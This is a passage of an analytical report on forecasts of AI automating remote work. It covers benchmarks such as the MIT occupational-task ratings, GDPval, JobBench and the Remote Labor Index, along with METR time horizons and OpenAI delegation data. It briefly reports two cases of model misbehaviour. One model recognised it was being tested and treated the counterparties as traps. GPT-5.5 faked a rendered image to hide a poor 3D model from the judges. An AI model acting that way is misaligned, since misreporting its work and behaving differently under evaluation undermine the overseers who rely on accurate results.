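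From 2023 to early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Following the same people is useful because the average of a changing group can move even if nobody in it changes their mind. The loose definition also matters less if each person keeps using the same one. But Erdil has answered at least three differently worded questions since 2023, so changes in one person's forecasts may partly reflect changes in the question.

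The effects of a forecaster's beliefs, the milestone and the date of asking are easiest to compare when only one of them varies. In the 2023 dialogue, only beliefs differed, and the medians were 36 years apart. In Alexander's forecasts, all made at one time, changing the question from what AI can do to what it does adds about ten years. Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 rose from 23% to at least 35% in three months, with the same milestone. For these forecasters, beliefs seem to matter most. In the surveys, by contrast, similar groups gave dates 69 years apart depending on whether they were asked about every task or every occupation. The likely reason for the difference is that people who spend hundreds of hours on a question are less easily swayed by its wording.

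FutureSearch also points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next. If they know they will soon expect AI earlier, they should expect it earlier now. The moves in 2025 towards later dates are some evidence against a simple, permanent bias in one direction.

### Who decides, and when

Judges could in principle settle the 2023 question by trying AI out in randomly chosen remote jobs. Verifying a 99% threshold would take about 300 trials, all of them successful. But each trial would have to last long enough to tell a good employee from a bad one. If that took six months, the model would be six months old by the time the judges reached a verdict. A panel vote, like the Forecasting Research Institute's, is much cheaper, but it measures what the panel believes.

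The AI Futures Project's milestones would be hard to judge for a different reason. Companies are unlikely to face a choice between laying off all their engineers and giving up AI, so judges would have to ask managers which they would choose. The managers might not know, and could have commercial reasons to exaggerate.

Prediction markets also need resolution rules, but the creator of the Manifold question about drop-in workers had not decided what share of remote workers AI must be able to replace. Suppose a trader gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to replace half of remote workers by some date and a 30% chance that it will be able to replace 99%. If the creator seems equally likely to choose either share, a fair price is 55%, which matches neither of the trader's forecasts. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that people on such sites constantly try to exploit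 the resolution rules, and that the sites cover only a small number of questions.

Markets are also hard to use for forecasting distant dates. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract that is certain to pay a dollar in 14 years is worth 58 cents today. Erdil said in the 2023 dialogue that it was hard to tell what financial markets would look like if investors expected AGI soon, so he gave little weight to the fact that they didn't seem to.

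The remaining option is to score forecasts of earlier events. Redwood Research wished that Anthropic had made such intermediate predictions when it forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood's author thought about 6% likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues did make them in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The initial estimate depended on how they combined the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%.

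By November, AI's effect on the speed of research seemed to be five months ahead of the same scenario. If both gradings are right, the scenario predicted progress that was too fast in most areas but too slow in the one its authors consider most important for what happens next. The average across areas would therefore be misleading about research speed.

### What a record of short forecasts is worth

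The widest recent comparison of AI forecasts with outcomes is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which covers 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

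In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many people accused Todd of believing company leaders' hype, but the article's figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued also turned out to be too low.

The many errors that Todd counts are a good reason to distrust forecasts that depend on AI improving slowly at things people already measure. They are weaker evidence about whose forecast is right for the 99% threshold. The errors are not independent, because a single burst of progress would prove everyone who expected slower progress wrong at once. A mathematics score can also rise quickly because AI gets better at one kind of work, while automating 99% of remote jobs depends on the skills AI learns last.

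Erdil was wrong about the olympiad and about revenue, but neither result tests the belief on which the 40-year median largely rested, that odd gaps in AI's abilities would keep it out of ordinary jobs. Dwarkesh Patel still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that missing learning abilities make AI less productive at work, and that it is naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar jobs. Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030. Forecasters could better track whether the gaps are closing by predicting how many complete remote projects AI can deliver to a client's satisfaction, which testers can check every few months.

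## Measuring AI on samples of occupational tasks

No one knows what percentage of paid tasks AI can do today, which makes it harder to judge forecasts of when it will reach 90% or 99%. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech have probably come closest to measuring it, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They asked experienced workers to rate AI's attempts at 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, and they project that AI could succeed at up to 97% of such tasks by 2030. That would cover only about 61% of the full O\*NET list, and possibly much less, which is far below a 99% threshold.

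### How workers rated AI's attempts

The researchers started with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and had the language model GPT-4 pick out those where a language model could save at least 10% of the worker's time. GPT-5 then turned each of these tasks into scenarios of about 150 words. A scenario for a bookkeeping clerk might list a month's bank transactions to be reconciled. Every scenario had to contain all the information needed and require only a written answer.

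The researchers then collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The raters were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater confirmed that a scenario was realistic and then scored five models' answers to it. The researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written the answers. The raters gave 60,845 ratings across 12,078 scenarios.

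Raters used a scale from 1 to 9, judging each answer as a manager might.

| Score | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Not usable as it stands: 1–3 needs substantial or complete rework, 4–6 needs edits | 40% |
| 7 | Usable without edits, but only just good enough | 10% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, and as good as an average worker's | 23% |
| 9 | Usable without edits, and better than an average worker's | 27% |

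Across all the models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were superior. The relevant figure is 60% for a definition that requires only acceptable work, as Nilsson's did. The 2019 definition by Zhang and colleagues requires better work than the median paid worker's, for which the closest figure is 27%.

The study included no answers written by people, so the raters compared AI with an average worker they had in mind. That makes the 40% failure rate hard to interpret, because managers edit human drafts too. If raters would have sent back a quarter of the answers written by experienced clerks, an AI that succeeded 75% of the time would already match those clerks at producing acceptable work. Mixing human answers with the AI ones would have shown how often raters found human work acceptable.

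The ratings also depend on how good an answer looks to someone who doesn't have to use it, so a neatly laid out tax calculation can be rated highly even if it is wrong. The researchers ran attention checks and replaced about 43% of their initial data. This should have removed most of the careless ratings, but even careful raters could miss some errors.

### How fast the scores are rising

Mertens and colleagues found that AI's progress looked more like a rising tide than the "crashing waves" in their paper's title, which are sudden jumps from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. When a task took people ten times as long, AI's success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower, and newer models improved about as much on long tasks as on short ones.

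In the second quarter of 2024, the best models produced acceptable work on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, that share had risen to just over 70%.

The researchers extended this trend using the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures. A 60% success rate equals odds of 1.5 to 1. In their fitted model, the odds grow by about half every year, which would take them to about 15 to 1 by the start of 2030, a success rate of 94%. The published projection for 2030, which allows for tasks of different lengths, is 88% to 97%. The projection is 85% to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for superior work.

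By the same formula, AI would reach a 90% success rate on 90-minute tasks in late 2028, but 99% only in about 2034. That gap comes mostly from the shape of the curve, because the study has little data on success rates that high. In the period it covers, the best models could be expected to reach 80% only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

The projection also assumes that AI keeps improving as fast as it did between mid-2024 and late 2025. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power, and algorithms and chips may improve more slowly. But the newest model they tested dates from August 2025, and scores on another test of office work have risen much faster since then.

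### From the tested tasks to all tasks

An AI that succeeded at 97% of these tasks would not meet a 97% threshold for all work, because the researchers left out tasks that language models can't help with. Of the 18,786 O\*NET tasks, 11,768 (62.6%) passed GPT-4's check. If the AI fails at all the others, the share of the full list it can do is its success rate on the included tasks multiplied by 0.626.

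| Result | Tasks like those tested | All O\*NET tasks, if AI fails at the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Superior work, all models | 27% | 17% |
| At least average-worker quality, all models | 49.7% | 31% |
| At least minimally sufficient, all models | 60% | 38% |
| Minimally sufficient, low projection for 2030 | 88% | 55% |
| Minimally sufficient, high projection for 2030 | 97% | 61% |
| A perfect score | 100% | 63% |

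Even a perfect score would leave AI 27 percentage points short of a 90% threshold. To reach 90%, AI would also have to do about 73% of the tasks that failed GPT-4's check, many of which are physical.

This conversion is too generous to AI in one respect. A task qualified if AI could save a tenth of the time it takes, so the other nine-tenths might be manual work. The scenarios tested only what someone could do in writing, so an AI could succeed at a repair task by writing good instructions without repairing anything. That probably explains the odd result that AI did best on the tasks of people who install, maintain and repair things, with a 69% success rate, compared with 56% for computer and mathematical work and 50% for law.

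Matthew Barnett estimates that about 34% of O\*NET tasks can be done remotely. If that is right, at least 46% of the tasks that passed GPT-4's check can't be done entirely remotely. A 97% success rate on the remote tasks alone would cover about 33% of the full list.

The conversion is too harsh in another respect. GPT-4 was judging whether a language model could help with each task, and the conversion gives AI no credit for tasks that failed this check, so a self-driving lorry would get no credit for driving. The conversion also counts every O\*NET entry equally, however many hours people spend on it, and treats a 97% success rate as if AI could reliably do 97% of the tasks.

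Supplying all the information also made the tasks easier. The scenarios left out steps such as a clerk opening the firm's software to reconcile accounts, finding the missing invoice and asking a colleague about an odd payment. Murray quotes the lead author, Matthias Mertens, in *How will AI automation hit* as warning that the success rates don't mean employers can or should automate the same share of tasks today.

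Researchers could get closer to the task-share definition by sampling tasks from all of O\*NET in proportion to hours worked and testing AI on them in real workplaces. But checking whether a robot can repair a boiler costs far more than asking somebody to read 700 words, which is presumably why nobody has run such tests on thousands of tasks.

### GDPval and professional work

GDPval covers fewer occupations than the MIT study, but its tasks are closer to real work. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI chose its 44 occupations because they have large total wages and at least 60% of their tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created 1,320 tasks from their own work. The tasks came with any files needed and took an expert seven hours on average. In typical tasks, a lawyer writes a brief or a financial analyst models a company's cash flows.

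For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the AI's work at least as good. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 47.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, and GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 84.9%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

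The odds of matching or beating the expert rose about ninefold in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the rate in the MIT projection, that increase would have taken more than five years. The tests themselves may account for some of the difference. OpenAI has published the 220 tasks, so developers could be training their models for this kind of work. Newer models are also much better at opening and editing files, which the MIT scenarios never required. Still, it is hard to keep treating the MIT projection as an upper bound when results on a test of similar work have improved this quickly.

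A score of 84.9% describes performance on a selection of tasks, not the share of professional work that AI can do. ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, made this point at a central bankers' conference in June 2026. He said that the figure, by then about 80%, was for selected white-collar tasks and not for whole occupations.

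A score of 84.9% doesn't mean that 84.9% of the AI's work was usable. A client might accept the version that the grader liked less, or reject both. Ties also raise the score, because they count the same as wins. Suppose two equally good accountants compete, and graders call one comparison in five a tie. Each accountant wins 40% of the time and ties 20%, so each scores 60%. The score at which AI equals the professional is therefore above 50%, and it rises with the share of ties. Graders also often disagreed, with any two reaching the same verdict only 71% of the time.

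On the other hand, the experts AI was compared with were probably better than the median worker in the 2019 definition, since they needed at least four years' experience and a record of promotion or professional recognition.

The 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a bit less than a third of all US wages. If AI could do 85% of the work in every one of them, that work would account for about a quarter of all US wages. GDPval samples only part of the work in these occupations, leaving out tasks that depend on talking to people, on a firm's own software or on knowledge that nobody has written down. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context, as many requests at work do.

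OpenAI has since reported results on other versions of GDPval, so the original series is hard to continue. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores on an adaptation by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,494, a large lead, but the ratings don't show how often either model matches a professional. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because it took only 24 steps per task instead of 45. By November, OpenAI was using an internal second version with longer projects from fields such as consulting and finance. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on this version by 6.2 percentage points.

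### The same AI on a different sample

Claude Opus 4.7 scores 80.3% on GDPval but only 45.9% on *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which is built from tasks that workers say they would like to hand over to AI. JobBench has 130 tasks in 35 occupations, and this score covers only the harder half of the tasks. In GDPval, a reporter's task is to edit a story from a packet of sources that somebody has already put together, whereas in JobBench the AI has to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance and work out which communities are at risk.

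JobBench's lower score is due partly to messier tasks and partly to stricter marking. JobBench groups yes-or-no criteria into chains and gives credit only if the AI meets every criterion in a chain. An AI that meets each criterion 90% of the time would get credit for a chain of five only 59% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Nobody has scored professionals in the same way, so a score of 45.9% doesn't show that AI has less than half of human ability.

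Scores can be even lower on other tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% when the test launched in November. The test covers 11 fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and has 206 tasks, according to the update *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from O\*NET, because they expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few fields where the best models are worth their price. That is a good reason to test those fields to see which model is best, but it is the wrong approach for a task-share definition, because GDPx leaves out insurance, real estate and government, where many people do ordinary paid work.

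### Estimates of exposure

Exposure estimates cover far more occupations than direct tests because they don't require trying AI on the work. A person, or often a language model, rates whether AI could do or help with a task or skill based on its description. The Iceberg Index, which researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory published in 2025, compares the skills used in US occupations with what existing AI tools can do, and weights the overlap by wages. The overlap is worth an estimated 11.7% of US wage value, or about $1.2 trillion a year.

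The index doesn't show that AI can do 11.7% of the work, much less that it can replace 11.7% of workers. A tool designed to do a payroll clerk's work may not do it well. Even on tasks that GPT-4 had picked as suitable for language models, 40% of the answers in the MIT study needed edits or rework. The overlap may also be spread across small parts of many jobs, without covering all of any one job.

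Exposure figures also vary widely with the standard used. GPT-4's check for the MIT study was itself an exposure estimate, and it found 62.6% of tasks exposed, counting any task on which AI could save at least 10% of the time. The most common measure, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, requires a saving of about half. Some of the gap between the Iceberg and GPT-4 figures arises because the first is a share of wages and the second a share of listed tasks, but GPT-4's lower threshold probably explains much of it. Neither figure measures what AI can do. They are mainly useful for showing which occupations are worth testing, and even for that they go out of date as new tools appear.

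### Records of actual use

Usage records show what people ask AI to do, including work that no task list mentions. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between April and November 2026, weekly requests per active business user to the company's large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. People evidently found more work for the stronger models, but the number of requests doesn't show how much of it the models finished.

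The economists also checked whether AI use grows more in the kinds of work where the models improve more. They grouped GDPval tasks into 19 departments, such as engineering and marketing, and compared each department's gain in GDPval score from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 with the growth in its use of the stronger models. The correlation was 0.34, so the gains account for only about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, a correlation of that size could easily occur by chance.

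Rapid growth can also start from a very small base. Diario TI's *OpenAI detecta una brecha creciente en el uso empresarial de agentes* (2026) reports that weekly business users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased 108-fold in legal departments from February, compared with fivefold among engineers. OpenAI's public page gave no absolute numbers, so engineers using Codex could still have far outnumbered lawyers. The article also notes that OpenAI's records cover only its own customers, and that the amount of text a model produces is a poor guide to its value.

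A worse AI can be used more than a better one. A clerk may send ten requests to an assistant that keeps making payroll mistakes and then do the payroll by hand, but would send only one if the assistant got it right first time. Low use is just as hard to interpret, because a firm may have banned AI or never tried it. Usage records are therefore better evidence of how far AI has spread than of which tasks it can automate, and they can't show that a task is automated unless they also record who finished it.

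### The measures compared

The MIT study comes closest to the 2019 definition's task list. GDPval has the best human comparison because its graders looked at work that a person had actually done.

| Measure | Task list | Weighting | Human comparison | Pass mark | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 task-share definition, Zhang and colleagues | All O\*NET tasks except those reserved for people | None stated | Median person paid for the task in 2019 | Better than that person, on over 90% of tasks | Unpaid work, cost |
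| MIT study, Mertens and colleagues | 6,648 O\*NET tasks that language models could help with | Each rating counts equally | The rater's idea of an average worker | Usable without edits (7 or more) | Most physical work, finding information, using software, dealing with people |
| GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues | 1,320 tasks in 44 mostly digital occupations, with 220 in the published comparisons | Occupations chosen by total wages | An experienced professional's finished work | Better or equally good in a blind comparison | Physical work, other occupations, conversation, firms' own software |
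| JobBench, Li and colleagues | 130 tasks in 35 occupations | Groups of criteria carry different weights | None | Every criterion in a chain | Physical work, and work that people would rather keep |
| Iceberg Index | Skills used in US occupations | Wages | None | AI tools appear able to do it | How well AI does the work, and whether anyone uses it |
| Usage records, OpenAI | Whatever business customers ask for | Number of requests | None | None | Other companies' AI, the quality of the result, and work nobody has tried giving to AI |

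## Measuring AI on whole remote projects and jobs

GDPval tests AI on single tasks, whereas the remote-worker definition is about whole jobs. Freelance projects fall in between, each with a client, a price and a finished product. On the main test that uses such projects, the best public AI model now matches or beats the original professional on 41.3% of them, up from a best score of 2.5% a year earlier.

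### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 240 projects that professionals had already finished, mostly for paying clients. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. One client wanted five short animations to show off a new pair of earbuds, and another wanted furniture layouts for a flat and three designs for its bathroom. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

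The AI gets the client's brief and files, and can't ask questions. Three human judges then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether it passes. The work passes if it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed marking schemes first, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look amateurish.

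The professional's own work is the standard, so it scores 100% by definition. As in the MIT study, there is no score for another professional given the same work. This gap hardly mattered when AI scored 2.5%, but it matters more as scores rise.

The automation rate counts every project equally, regardless of price. Manus, the AI agent that scored highest in the first results, passed 2.5% of projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

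### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, run the index. The July scores in the table come from their leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The November scores come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch report on the leaderboard of 10 November.

| Date | Best score | Next best |
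|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, 2.5% | Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% | Claude Opus 4.8, 8.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, 21.3% |

The July leaderboard gives no confidence intervals. For a score of 41.3%, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead is much too large to be luck. (The researchers published ten of the projects and keep 230 private. Scale Labs says that official scores use only the private ones, but the published percentages fit a total of 240. For example, 8.33% is exactly 20 projects out of 240, and 41.3% would be 99.)

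Some of the rise came from giving the AI more resources. In the first tests, agents spent an average of $2.34 on each project. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second AI also criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first AI revised it. The higher scores are fair because an employer could do all this too, but gains from better software and bigger budgets may not recur every few months.

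The Center for AI Safety says the best score is doubling every three months. That can't last long, because the score would pass 100% in the spring. It makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success, which can keep growing without the score passing 100%. The odds have risen about 27-fold since October 2025, and at that average rate AI would reach 90% around August 2027 and 99% around mid-2028. These dates depend heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. Without it, the best score is 21.3%, and the same method gives mid-2028 for 90% and mid-2029 for 99%. Both estimates assume that progress won't slow on the hardest projects.

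### Why a project is not a job

Upwork divides freelance work into 64 categories, and the index covers 23 of them. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with clients, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also left out physical work, such as photography on location. They excluded search-engine optimization because its results take time to appear, and desktop software because judges view everything in a web browser.

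Most of these exclusions probably make AI look better, because the missing work depends on other people or on results that arrive late. But the researchers also dropped content writing, because they thought AI could already do many of those projects and including them would reveal little. This exclusion makes AI look worse. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so 41.3% could be too high or too low for freelance work as a whole.

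The index is an even rougher guide to the work of remote employees. It includes a lot of video, 3D modelling and graphic design, but no bookkeeping. Like the scenarios in the MIT study, each project comes with all the information the AI needs. The index also doesn't test whether an AI can deal with the long-term consequences of its decisions, as an employee must, because each project ends on delivery.

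Fable 5.2's results on a different test suggest that this matters. Its lead on freelance projects did not carry over to Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs test in which AI runs a simulated vending business for a year. thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model did poorly, negotiating badly, paying 40% more for its stock, and having trouble with memory. It also detected that it was in a test and judged that suppliers and customers might be traps, so it might do better in a real business.

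AI is further from being able to do many of the jobs that people do partly at a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, but only under a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. He points out that this excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

### Why the index cannot verify 99%

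If a future model's true failure rate on projects like these is *p*, its chance of passing all 230 private projects is (1 − *p*)^230. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.3%. A perfect score would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails less than about 1.3% of the time, which is not enough to establish a 99% success rate.

To show that, the model would have to pass 299 projects in a row. If it failed one, it would need 473 projects in total, and if it failed two, 628. A model with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of passing 299 projects in a row, so a fair test would need to be much longer. The existing 230 projects are enough to show that a model meets a 90% threshold, as long as it fails no more than 15.

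These figures assume that the projects are a random sample of the work that the definition covers. Suppose they represent only 95% of that work, and an AI can do all of the 95% but half of the rest. It would score 100% on the index, but its true success rate would be 97.5%. That 2.5-point error would matter little for an AI scoring around 40%, but it is more than twice the 1% failure rate that a 99% threshold allows. Adding more projects of the same kinds would not reduce the error, because they would leave out the same work.

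Judges' errors have a similar effect. If judges wrongly reject 3% of good work and wrongly accept 3% of bad work, an AI with a true success rate of 41% will score about 42%. A perfect AI will score 97%, so no AI could be expected to reach 99%. Mazeika and colleagues had two of their own team recheck 50 projects and found no good work that the judges had rejected. By the same formula, this shows only that such mistakes occur less than 5.8% of the time.

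Wrongly accepted work distorts scores most when they are low. With the same 3% error rates, an AI that could do 1% of projects would score about 4%. The researchers therefore rechecked every success in the first results by hand, which was manageable when the best agent had only six.

Judging also gets harder as AI improves. Early AI work often had obvious faults, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Judges took 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict and agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work gets better.

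AI can't yet replace human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. But it then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human judges scored them at 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while the 3D model the picture was supposed to come from was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at it, and AI is still bad at that kind of computer use.

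### Why a time horizon is not a share of jobs

METR's time horizon seems to offer a way around small samples, because it summarizes AI's ability in a single number that has grown fairly steadily. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results, in which the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

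1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *h* is the time horizon at 50% success, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80% success is shorter. It was 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview in May 2026. In February, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) forecast a 50% horizon of about one day by the end of the year.

Many jobs require reliability far above 50% or 80%. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours. Extending the same curve gives a 99% horizon of less than four minutes. The curve is unreliable that far from the data, but the example shows that a long 50% horizon is weak evidence that an AI can do work that has to be right nearly every time.

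The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI notes that horizons for work done by looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. An AI with a five-hour horizon for software might therefore have a horizon of only three to seven minutes for filling in forms on an unfamiliar website. Most remote jobs include both kinds of work, and an average of the two horizons would not be accurate for either.

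The idea of a horizon doesn't work on the Remote Labor Index. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken the professional, AI's success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. AI still couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but it could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. An AI that succeeds on 45% of projects at every length has no 50% horizon, and one that succeeds on 55% at every length has an infinite one. In both cases, the automation rate describes the AI's ability much better.

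A horizon is useful for tracking progress on similar tasks. To turn it into a share of jobs, a forecaster would need to know how long every task in each job takes, how the AI's success rate falls as each kind of task gets longer, and how many failures the employer could tolerate.

### Epoch's attempts to automate its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do three tasks from Ho's own job. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and counted it as done only if the result was good enough to use.

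| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | 50% chance of success by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model | It worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Readable, but with so many small errors that Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
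| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | One AI copied the main text to one site, but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho thought the website would take a person several days, whereas moving an article takes about two hours. Yet Ho expected AI to complete the website first. Software has received more attention from AI companies and is easier to test.

Ho did not expect to be out of a job by 2029, even if all three forecasts came true. The forecast tasks were not the hardest parts of the job, and automating them would leave more time for others. If AI could write good questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, the hard part would be listening to the guest and asking a good follow-up. Ho argued that people who say a job is "just" some task, and then forecast when AI will do it, tend to give dates that are too early. The remaining obstacles are hard to list in advance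 because people often discover them only when the earlier ones are gone.

Epoch has since repeated the exercise with more of its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The score is a share of the points on a marking scheme, not a share of tasks, so a draft article could score well and still be useless to its editor. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

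That is a much weaker result than the 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.2 was also the leading model. The tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Epoch's staff know their own work, so they can spot a misleading graph or a missing step that a judge with 20 minutes and somebody else's brief might overlook. Epoch's work also requires AI to find the background information itself. But Epoch is one small research organisation, and its standards may be higher than those of most employers.

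### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has many more records of AI doing real work for an employer, because its researchers hand tasks to AI agents all day. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents complete these tasks on their own. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

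The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives August-to-October figures for broader categories, including 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

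These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they could rise without the AI getting any better. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were writing serving code, the overall rate would be 52%. If researchers then made monitoring three-quarters of the total because it was going better, the rate would rise to about 66%. OpenAI has warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. Researchers may also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the progress.

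The 46% figure likewise leaves out everything that researchers kept for themselves, so it is not the share of a researcher's job that AI can do. Researchers who led the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. An agent can evidently contribute to the hardest part of a job even if it can't do the whole job alone.

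### Testing AI as an employee

A drop-in worker has to be worth hiring, so one useful measure is the cost of each result the employer accepts. With a budget of up to $150 per project, Fable 5 passed 15.8% of projects in July, so each success cost as much as $950. The average professional charged $633. At a pass rate of 41.3%, the same budget would lower the maximum cost per success to about $360.

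But the employer still has to pay somebody to do the projects on which AI fails. Trying AI first saves money only if attempting and checking the work costs less than the AI's success rate multiplied by the professional's price. For a $633 project, that limit was $100 with Fable 5, less than the maximum $150 budget, and is $261 with Fable 5.2. For the median project, priced at $200, the limit is only $83 even with Fable 5.2. These figures assume that AI is equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects. The index's own measure of cost savings leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which ones failed.

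Hiring decisions reflect all of these costs, at least roughly. Upwork told investors that AI was reducing clients' activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Job posts fell by 32% for writing and 20% for translation over 2025. The fall in writing posts fits Mazeika and colleagues' view that AI could already do many of those projects.

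These figures don't measure how much of the work AI is doing to a human standard. A café owner who used to pay $80 for a poster may now make a worse one with a chatbot and be happy with it. Demand can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. And some clients are hiring people to work *with* AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

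When OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers, 27 said they would rather have the company's newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, according to Infobae. The choice was hypothetical, and the researchers work for the company that makes the model. They were also choosing an assistant for themselves, and they would be there to correct its mistakes.

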